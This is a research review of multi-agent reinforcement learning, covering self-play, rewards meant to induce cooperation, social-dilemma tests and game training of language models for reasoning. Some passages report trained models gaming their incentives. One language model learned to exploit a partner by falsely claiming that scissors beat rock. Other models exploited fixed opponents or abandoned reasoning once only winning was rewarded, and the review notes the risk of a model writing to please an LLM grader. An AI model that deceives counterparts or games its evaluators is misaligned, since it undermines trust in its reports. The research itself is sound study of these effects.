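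In simulated races with one to eight identical drones, those trained against varied opponents crashed 23% of the time on average, compared with 78% for drones trained alone. In a separate set of four-drone races, the drones trained against opponents were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower. The drones trained alone took the most first places, because they flew as fast as they could and sometimes avoided crashing. However, they could not observe their rivals, so part of the difference in crashes must come from being able to see other drones rather than from competition. The drones trained against opponents did learn some things that go beyond the penalty for closeness. A policy's predicted future reward was lower along the path a rival was about to take, as well as right next to the rival.

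Geles and colleagues also raced the drones against Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss national champion. He finished all his solo trials, but in five one-on-one races he completed only 53% of the course on average before crashing, while the drone completed all of it. In four races against three drones, he averaged 58% and the drones 92%. He said that falling behind early forces a pilot to take riskier lines, but the drones did not fly more dangerously when behind. There were very few races, and the two sides did not have the same information. A motion-capture system gave the drones every competitor's position and speed, while Schaepper relied on his drone's camera.

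### When self-play stops teaching

An opponent that is also learning does not always provide a useful challenge. Bansal and colleagues first trained each agent only against the latest version of its opponent. One agent got ahead early and the other never recovered, as one would expect if lopsided games teach little.

The researchers then let agents also face older versions of their opponents. In humanoid sumo, agents trained only against the latest version won 25% of their games against agents trained in other ways. Those that met opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%. Drawing opponents from the whole of training reduced this to 35%, perhaps because the earliest humanoids fell over by themselves. For four-legged wrestlers, drawing from the whole of training worked best, possibly because even a four-legged beginner can hinder its opponent in a small ring.

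Agents can also become too used to particular opponents. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, agents did well against their usual opponent but poorly against agents from other training runs. Their win rates rose and fell as each side adapted to the other. When Geles and colleagues trained four of the Zurich drones together, the drones settled on racing lines that kept them apart, and they almost never collided. But when a drone from that group raced copies of itself, which all favored the same line, race completion fell to about 60%.

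The usual remedy for cycling is to train against a population of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, switching to paper against an opponent that always plays rock earns 1 a game. Against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, every choice earns 0 on average, so an agent gains nothing by switching. In a game with more room for skill, a varied pool rewards play that works against many kinds of opponent.

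The capture-the-flag study used its 30 agents in this way and matched players of similar skill to keep the results uncertain. Bansal and colleagues trained three sumo policies together, which made the humanoids stronger but had little effect on the four-legged bodies. In Zurich, a learning drone faced its own earlier versions three-quarters of the time and a fixed "league" of 20 policies the rest of the time. The league included reckless drones trained alone, opponents that self-play would not have produced.

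Training a population of agents reduces these problems but does not remove them. Jaderberg and colleagues say that keeping a population diverse is difficult, and they list this as a limit of their method. They also let two professional games testers practise against a fixed pair of agents on a single complicated map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently because they had learned the agents' favourite routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. In the Zurich league, race completion fell from about 90% with four drones, the number used in training, to 56% with eight.

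### Changing the reward but not the contest

Ngo supposes that behaviour depends little on the specific reward. The direct test is to change the reward, keep the competition the same and see whether the agents behave differently.

The clearest comparison of this kind is another drone-racing experiment. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones either alone or against a rival, using one of two rewards. A progress reward gave points for every bit of distance gained towards the next gate, with a bonus for gaining on any rival. A sparser reward gave 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it from behind and 50 for finishing a lap first. On two of the tracks, obstacles forced the drones to fly away from a gate before they could reach it. The table shows the simulation results for those two tracks.

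| | Progress reward | Sparser reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained alone** | Failed on both tracks | Finished 98% of runs on the simpler track, none on the harder |
| **Trained against a rival** | Still failed | Succeeded on both tracks |

The results in the sparser-reward column support the claim that competition taught skills, because the reward was the same and only the drones with a rival could handle the harder track. Competition also affected how they flew. On one track without obstacles, a drone's average speed dropped from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second if its opponent had crashed.

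The bottom row is evidence against the idea that the reward hardly matters. All those drones trained against a rival, but whether they succeeded depended on the reward. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that a drone rewarded for progress loses reward whenever it moves away from a gate, so it never learns to go round an obstacle. The comparison is imperfect because changing the drones' reward also changes the rivals they face, and even the sparser scheme rewarded drones for every gate.

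In older experiments, too, the choice of rewards affected what agents learned. Bansal's wrestlers learned to stand around if the reward for movement was never phased out. In capture the flag, agents that trained against themselves learned nothing when rewarded only for winning. Rewarding them with the game's standard points brought them to a reasonable level, though still below strong human players. When Geles and colleagues lowered the penalty for flying close to opponents, their drones flew faster but crashed more.

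All these changes affect how closely the reward guides an agent through the task. Ngo's designers would instead have to choose what the agents compete for. Three variations on hide-and-seek come closer to testing that choice. In one, Baker and colleagues gave hiders extra reward for eating food while nobody could see them. The agents went through the same first four stages as before, but the hiders now built their forts around the food. In another, each piece of food vanished when a hider ate it and a new one appeared elsewhere, and the hiders learned to build a fort large enough to cover the whole feeding area. If that area was too large, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

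The third variation dropped hiding. Seekers earned 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a huge fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation period to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The hiders used boxes as barriers under both rewards, but in this game they shut in their opponents instead of themselves. This game also had a different arena and different timing, so the reward may not be responsible for the change.

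A smaller change to the reward in the same food game gave a clearer result. Baker and colleagues penalised hiders for going near the outer wall at certain times, and then tried removing the penalty or applying it throughout. The hiders' main strategy in every version was to trap the seekers, but learning it took about 35 billion samples of experience without the penalty and 140 billion with it always on.

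None of these studies changed only the contested prize while keeping the world, the players and the rules the same, so whether it matters if agents fight over food or territory is largely untested. The studies do provide evidence that behaviour depends heavily on the reward when the reward is given for particular ways of playing.

### How general the skills were

Most of the transfer tests stayed close to the original task. Bansal and colleagues tested a humanoid sumo wrestler without an opponent, in gusts of wind it had not met in training. In the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest, the figures were 123 and 95. The skill did transfer, but the wrestler had already had a lot of practice at staying upright when pushed. The capture-the-flag agents coped with new maps, new teammates and different team sizes,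 but the game was the same. Both sets of drones flew successfully in the real world after training in simulation, but on tracks they had trained on.

The hide-and-seek agents faced the most demanding tests. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same physics simulator and let them continue learning. They compared these agents with curious agents and with agents starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight.

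The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object. These agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned the task slightly more slowly than agents that had never built anything. They seem to have learned to build a fort in hide-and-seek without learning much about building in general. The researchers suggest that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to separate from it, and that the successes on other tasks came from reusing ways of processing the scene.

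The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first at returning to their starting point, so the long contest may have improved their memory. Agents from the first stage were the best at counting, and performance got worse later. On the two construction tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as those that had also learned forts, ramps and box surfing.

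## Experiments with rewards designed to produce cooperation

Ngo expected agents to learn from cooperating as well as competing. But agents rewarded only for their own gain usually fail to cooperate in social dilemmas. Researchers have therefore tried adding other terms to the reward, for example by penalising inequality or rewarding agents for influencing each other.

### How scarcity produced aggression

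In 2017, Leibo and colleagues studied how self-interested agents behave in two simple grid games. In Gathering, two players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, and a picked apple grows back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Tagging a rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out. They trained agents for 40 million steps and measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in the game.

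Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a tagged rival stayed out for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. When apples regrew very fast, one agent couldn't pick them all, so it gained nothing by removing the other. The reward was 1 per apple throughout, which supports Ngo's view that much of an agent's behaviour comes from its circumstances rather than the reward function.

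In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the reward for joint captures made the wolves cooperate more. Some pairs found each other first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games.

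### Sharing reward across a team

Two games for five players, Cleanup and Harvest, have become common tests of cooperation. Players in both earn a reward of 1 per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and players who stay can eat the resulting apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the players strip completely never recovers. Players can also fine each other, which subtracts 1 from the reward of the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the target's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, found that agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

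The most direct remedy is to reward each agent for everyone's apples. Write $r_i$ for what agent $i$ earns in the game and $u_i$ for the reward it is trained on. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried

$$u_i = r_i + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The best value of $\eta$ was 0.85 in both games. With this value, an agent that cleans the river receives a reward of 0.85 for every apple another player eats, so cleaning can increase its reward even if it never eats an apple itself.

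The teams collected more in total, but very unequally. In Cleanup, the researchers found no solution with a total above 20 in which all five agents earned more than zero. The sharing formula does little to prevent this inequality, because an apple is worth almost as much to an agent when another agent eats it. Sharing can also produce what researchers call lazy agents. An agent that does nothing still gets rewarded when its teammates do well, so it may never learn to help.

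### Penalising unequal outcomes

Hughes and colleagues instead penalised agents for earning more or less than the others. They adapted a model from behavioural economics, which describes people as disliking inequality in either direction:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(\bar r_j - \bar r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(\bar r_i - \bar r_j,\,0)$$

Here $N$ is the number of players and $\bar r_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. The running total is necessary because players rarely eat apples at the same moment. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for being behind, which the researchers compare to envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Their strongest results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If one agent's running total is 10 and the other four have 2 each,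 the guilt term reduces the leader's reward at that step by $0.05 \times 8 = 0.4$, and the envy term reduces each of the others' rewards by $5 \times 8/4 = 10$.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. Cleaning quickly reduces a guilty agent's penalty because it produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help there, since fining a player who won't clean doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

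In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining players who took too much. The group lost a large share of its gains to these fines.

### Rewarding influence over others

Jaques and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for affecting what other agents do. The reward becomes $u_i = a\,r_i + b\,c_i$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights and $c_i$ measures influence:

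$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_i, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s next actions, given what agent $i$ did and what $j$ can observe, $s_j$. The second averages these probabilities over the other actions $i$ might have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose $j$ would on average go left or right with equal probability, but goes left 90% of the time after $i$'s latest action. Then $i$ receives a reward of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. The reward would be zero if $i$'s action made no difference to $j$.

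In the first experiment, one agent was shut in a box and another could either let it out or eat apples. Once training had settled, an agent rewarded only for apples never opened the box. An agent also rewarded for influencing others opened it in 88% of games, because an agent free to move can respond to others in many more ways.

In Cleanup, one influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. Other agents could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own view, although nobody had rewarded the influencer for signalling.

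In one further version, agents earned the influence reward for sending messages. In another, they estimated their own influence by learning to predict the others' actions. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training and includes the result for the inequality penalty from Hughes and colleagues.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequality penalty | 275 | 750 |
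| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, self-estimated | 392 | 588 |

All three influence rewards beat the selfish baseline, but none beat the inequality penalty in both games. The group's total can also be misleading. In some Harvest runs, it rose because one agent never learned to pick apples, which left one fewer harvester. The researchers excluded those runs.

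Influence is a proxy in Ngo's sense, since the researchers wanted it only for the coordination it might produce. But Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others without cooperating. Blocking a rival's path, for example, would also change what the rival does.

### Rewarding relatedness

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, base the reward on kinship. Each agent has a genotype, a list of $n$ genes, and $h_{ij}$ is the share of positions at which agents $i$ and $j$ have the same gene. The reward is

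$$u_i = r_i + \sum_{j\neq i} h_{ij}\, r_j$$

This reward is also shared, but the weight $h_{ij}$ that agent $i$ places on agent $j$'s reward depends on who agent $j$ is. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its partner $b$. The partner's gain is worth $h_{ij}b$ to the agent, so it should cooperate when $h_{ij}b > c$. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, which describes when natural selection favours helping a relative.

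The researchers tested the kinship reward with 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents could recognise each opponent but could not see its genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents above roughly the predicted level of relatedness and to defect against the rest. Without the kinship reward, they all defected. These results confirm that the agents learned to follow their new payoffs, but the test wasn't demanding, because the agents chose between only two actions and ignored all later consequences.

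Rosseau and colleagues' larger hope is similar to Ngo's. An agent related to two others that are unrelated to each other might learn to mediate between them or to side with one. They expect such shifting loyalties to produce an autocurriculum, and they plan to test this in a world where agents gather food and water, fight and reproduce.

### Paying for cooperation and learning to cooperate

One objection to all these rewards is that they change the game's equilibrium, so the agents may have learned to pursue a different payoff rather than to cooperate.

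Suppose the designer of the berry patch gives one agent a bonus reward of 5 whenever it leaves berries on the bushes. That agent does best by always cooperating, and the other does best by always stripping the bushes. A chart of the group's harvest would show an improvement, from 2 under mutual defection to 5, but the first agent gets none of that food and cooperates only because of the bonus.

Hughes and colleagues accept part of this, since they say that inequality penalties work by changing the payoffs agents experience. The guilty and envious agents in their experiments were clearly pursuing something other than apples. In one game, pressing a button sent an agent's own apples to its neighbour, and guilty agents often pressed it although this could only lose them apples. In another, envious agents took away a richer neighbour's apples without gaining any.

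One reply is that human cooperation may work the same way. The inequality model originally described people, and we do not usually say that someone who shares because they dislike unfairness has failed to learn cooperation.

The experiments also suggest that changed payoffs do not fully explain the gains. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalties, the benefits disappeared. A late penalty still makes defection less profitable, so part of the benefit must have come from prompt penalties helping agents connect their actions with distant consequences. In Jaques and colleagues' messaging experiment, the influence reward trained only the agents' messages, and their other actions were trained only on the reward from apples. The groups still collected more than selfish agents. No agent was rewarded for holding back from eating, although some of the gain may have come from better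 information instead of restraint.

A more direct test would be to remove the added reward and keep training the agents. Training has to continue because removing the reward would not change an agent that has stopped learning. Agents that cooperated only for the added reward should gradually return to defecting. Agents that had learned to reward cooperation and punish defection might keep doing so, because that can earn more reward under the original rules. These studies mostly compared agents trained with and without the added reward, which cannot distinguish these two kinds of agent.

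Another test is to pair an agent with a selfish stranger. An agent rewarded for cooperating unconditionally will let the stranger exploit it, whereas one that has learned to reciprocate should stop cooperating. Hughes and colleagues report that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable" and that cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to be guilty.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

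Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind and Google Brain, makes it routine to test agents with players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 80 test scenarios. Agents can train without limit in a game's world beforehand, but they cannot learn during the test. In some scenarios the unfamiliar players are a minority. In others the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the unfamiliar players' conventions. Only the tested agents' rewards count towards the score.

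The researchers found that training agents to maximise the group's reward often made them less robust to new social situations than training them to maximise their own. Hughes and colleagues had predicted something similar, arguing that agents trained on a group reward become too dependent on their particular teammates. Jaques and colleagues' Cleanup teams suggest how this could happen. If some agents clean and others only eat, an eater placed with strangers who also only eat will run out of food because none of them clean.

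*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still focuses on testing agents with unfamiliar partners, but researchers who use the suite do not always run those tests. For example, *CoDreamer* (2024) reports that agents that learn to predict their environment outperformed a standard method on four of the games. It trained the agents on the group's total reward and left out the test scenarios, so its results do not show whether they could cooperate with strangers.

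### Language models in social dilemmas

These failures can also occur in language models, even though their training data includes a great deal about cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several families of open models in three two-player games. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that models could not simply recognise it. In this game, all the models initially earned more than mutual defection would bring, but they became greedy when trained on their own rewards. They also became greedy in the other two games.

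The most complex game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins over several rounds. In each round, the coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, depending on private rock-paper-scissors hands. The players exchange a message and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for everything, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less gives them all up, the average is 50. Models trained on their own reward told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins anyway.

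Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit, so Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an *opponent shaping* method. The Cooperative AI Foundation's online course *Cooperative Agents* explains opponent shaping as choosing a policy for its effect on how the other agent learns, instead of treating the other agent's policy as fixed.

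Ordinary training strengthens an action according to its *advantage*, $A^1_t$, which is how much better it turned out for the learner than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t + \kappa\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if the learner has recently done better than expected, and training then strengthens actions that help the partner. If the learner has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training weakens those actions. The result resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move.

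The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for the trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

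Models trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much better protected. Piche and colleagues also froze one of these models and trained a new model against it, rewarding the new model only for its own coins. The new model learned to cooperate because that was the most profitable response. This result bears directly on the changed-equilibrium objection, because the frozen model could sustain cooperation with a partner that received no bonus for cooperating. When the researchers instead trained a new model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, the new model learned to exploit it, in part by claiming that scissors beat rock.

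The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs on a different model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. The researchers tested only two-player games.

These studies measure how agents behave inside the game, and few examine what the agents aim at outside it. Agents trained in one Melting Pot world often cannot operate in another, because the observations and available actions can differ. Language models can take on other tasks, but Piche and colleagues measured the models' rewards only in the dilemmas. A model that shares coins with a cooperative partner might care about the partner, about fairness, or only about its own coins over many rounds. Its play in Trust-and-Split could look the same in all three cases.

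## Language models trained on games for the sake of reasoning

Some researchers train language models on games, hoping to make them better at other tasks, usually mathematics. This tests Ngo's skills claim more directly than hide-and-seek did, because maths exams have very little in common with games like noughts and crosses.

### One model playing both sides

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with a three-card deck and one card in each player's hand), and a game in which players trade resources that they value differently. The researchers describe competitive pressure as a "training scaffold" for reasoning that carries over to other tasks, and were not particularly trying to produce strong players.

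A single model plays both sides. On each turn it receives a description of the game and its role, writes out its reasoning, and then chooses a move. The reward comes only when the game ends and is based only on the result, not on the reasoning. The winning side gets +1 and the losing side −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

The two roles are not equally easy. Moving first in noughts and crosses is an advantage, so winning as the first player is weaker evidence of good play than winning as the second. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $b$ of the results for each role in each game, and compare every result $R$ with it:

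$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

If the first player has averaged 0.3 and the second −0.3, a draw has an advantage $A$ of roughly −0.3 for the first player and +0.3 for the second.

When the researchers removed these averages, the models stopped reasoning. Within about 200 training steps, their responses shrank from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing, sometimes just the word "bet", and their maths scores fell from 35% to 12%. With the averages in place, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The designers wanted reasoning but rewarded only winning, so the reward gave the models no direct incentive to keep reasoning when training became unstable.

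The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six of which test mathematics. The other two test graduate-level science and general academic knowledge. For the middle column, the models learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
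| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Most of the improvement did not require all three games. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after playing only Kuhn poker.

The large gains all went to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The two models that had already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. They may have had less left to learn from games, but game training may also have taught the base models some of what instruction training teaches. Before game training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its noughts-and-crosses games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. Across six games, self-play raised the model's win rate from 18.7% to 59.5%, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-trained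 model without game training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits from the games that are also useful in maths. A poker player with a weak card can work out what happens after folding and after calling, much as a student can solve an equation by checking each possible value of $n$. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates of case-by-case analysis do not establish that the model carried the habit over from games to maths, since any model that had learned to write more careful reasoning would probably consider separate cases more often.

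### Self-play against fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against fixed opponents to test whether an improving opponent mattered. Training against a random player failed. Training against either of two other language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off and stayed below those from self-play.

A model trained against one fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games against it at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. A model trained by self-play won 51–52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the first model was exploiting its opponent while the self-play model kept learning. The win rates are poor evidence for this, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy. The benchmark scores are better evidence, since both models played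 the same games and the self-play model reasoned better afterwards.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found a larger difference. They trained one model on Kuhn poker by self-play and another against fixed expert opponents. The model trained against experts could still play poker but scored zero on all five other games tested. These zeros suggest that it could no longer produce valid moves in those games, which is a more basic failure than bad strategy. The comparison covered only games, so it doesn't show how training against a fixed opponent affects maths.

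### Adding a cooperative game

Liu and colleagues used only zero-sum games, but Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a cooperative game, Mini Hanabi, as well as noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker. Mini Hanabi is a small version of a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints to help each other play cards in the right order, and both earn a reward of 1 for each card that either plays successfully.

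Training that included the cooperative game did not improve the model's reasoning when it worked alone any more than training only on competitive games did. Qwen3-4B averaged 60.7 on seven benchmarks before training and 62.8 after training on all three games. A model trained only on competitive games, with Liu and colleagues' method, scored 63.8.

Yuan and colleagues were more interested in how models work together. They put several copies of a model into two existing systems, one in which the copies debate an answer and one in which they collaborate on it. Training on all three games raised the average score from 72.5 to 76.0 in the debates and from 79.1 to 82.2 in the collaborations. The researchers say that cooperative training helped most in the cooperative system, but their results give this little support. A model trained only on Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game, averaged 81.5 there,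 the same as a model trained only on Kuhn poker, which is competitive. Their largest gain, 10 points on the AIME maths competition, amounts to only three more correct answers, because the test has 30 questions.

Cooperation and competition can also be part of the same game. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a model solve a maths problem and then discuss its answer with a critic. The critic tries to help the model correct a wrong answer or to talk it out of a right one, and the model doesn't know which. Two rounds of this training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 49.4% to 51.7%. The rewards depend on known maths answers, so the game directly trains much of what its designers want. Liu and colleagues improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 3.4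 points without training it on any maths problems, although the two teams measured their scores differently.

### Winning by tricks

A model can win a game by reasoning well or by following a rule that is useful only in that game. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for winning reinforces both. In poker, a model might list the possible outcomes and compare their expected values, or it might remember that a king beats a queen.

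Their solution is to have GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and grade it. One grade, $\varphi$, runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the particular game to 1 for abstract reasoning that would apply elsewhere. The other, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The advantage then becomes

$$A' = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

Suppose a win has an advantage of 1. If the model won by abstract reasoning that developed well, $A'$ is 1.2. If it won with a memorised trick and its reasoning got worse, $A'$ is −0.2, so training discourages what it did even though it won.

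Oddly, the formula makes training push harder against good reasoning when the model loses. If a loss has an advantage of −1, a model that lost despite excellent reasoning gets −0.8, while one that lost with a trick gets only −0.2. With these extreme grades and no draws, abstract reasoning still comes out ahead on average as long as it wins more than 30% of its games.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games as Liu and colleagues. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME and from 50% to 60% on AMC, another competition. When they ran Liu and colleagues' method with the official code, the AMC score was 45%, below the untrained model. These tests are small. This version of AMC has 40 questions, so 45%, 50% and 60% mean 18, 20 and 24 correct answers. On another maths benchmark, Liu and colleagues' method scored 18 points higher than the untrained model and slightly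 higher than Feng and colleagues' method.

The grades also reward the desired skill directly, which is possible because a language model writes its reasoning in words that another language model can assess. Ngo thought that designers would settle for rewards like food because the skills they wanted would be much harder to recognise. Grading brings back the problem of rewarding a test, since the model may learn to write in whatever way GPT-4 considers abstract. Two other language models broadly agreed with GPT-4's grades, and human judges also rated the trained model's reasoning as more abstract, so the grades are less likely to reflect one grader's quirks. The language models could still share a weakness that training exploits.

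### More games and a larger teacher

Three games are too few to offer much variety in training. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write more. One model designs the rules and another writes the code, while a fixed part of the program handles rewards and hidden information. A third model, from a different family, then programs the game again from the same rules. If the two versions ever give different winners, the researchers discard the game. This process added 26 games to the original three, and changes to the rules, board sizes and notation produced 336 variants in all.

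The student model first imitates the reasoning and moves of a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher plays against itself. The student then plays against itself and learns from winning and losing. Li and colleagues also had students imitate the same teacher playing only the original three games, or solving logic, spatial and maths problems, with the same amount of text for each. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

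| Starting model | Before training | Non-game problems | Original three games | New and original games | The same, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The smallest model gained 19.4 points. It could have gained 15.3 of these, almost four-fifths, by imitating the same teacher on ordinary problems. Imitating the teacher on games instead added 1.7, and self-play added the remaining 2.4. For Mistral, imitation on games was clearly worse than imitation on ordinary problems, and self-play didn't make up the difference.

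Only the second stage uses a reward for winning, so only those 2.4 points can come from the kind of training Ngo described. Any further reinforcement learning might have produced some of that gain. Li and colleagues did not give the model trained on ordinary problems a second stage, although problems with known answers are well suited to reinforcement learning. The gain also depended on how the researchers calculated the average to subtract from each result. With Liu and colleagues' method, self-play raised the score only from 62.5 to 62.7.

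There is better evidence that the content of the games mattered. The student that imitated games scored 45.7 on maths, against 40.6 for the student that imitated ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition maths. The student that imitated only the original three games scored 39.6. Li and colleagues think the new games helped more because many of them involve arithmetic, such as adding up the value of a hand. Variety also helped. With the same amount of text, students averaged 59.1 after learning from 4 families of games and 63.5 after learning from 23.

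When the students imitated only the teacher's moves, the score fell from 45.5 to 28.8. They therefore benefited from the reasoning the teacher wrote while playing.

### When random rewards work too

All these results are hard to interpret because some models get better at maths even when their rewards are meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems, and compared the usual method of rewarding correct answers with rewarding answers at random or rewarding wrong ones. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points and rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers.

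The effect depends heavily on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that the gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how much one update can change each word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a word at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, so the limit doesn't restrict its rise. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, but likely words have more room to rise, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with maths.

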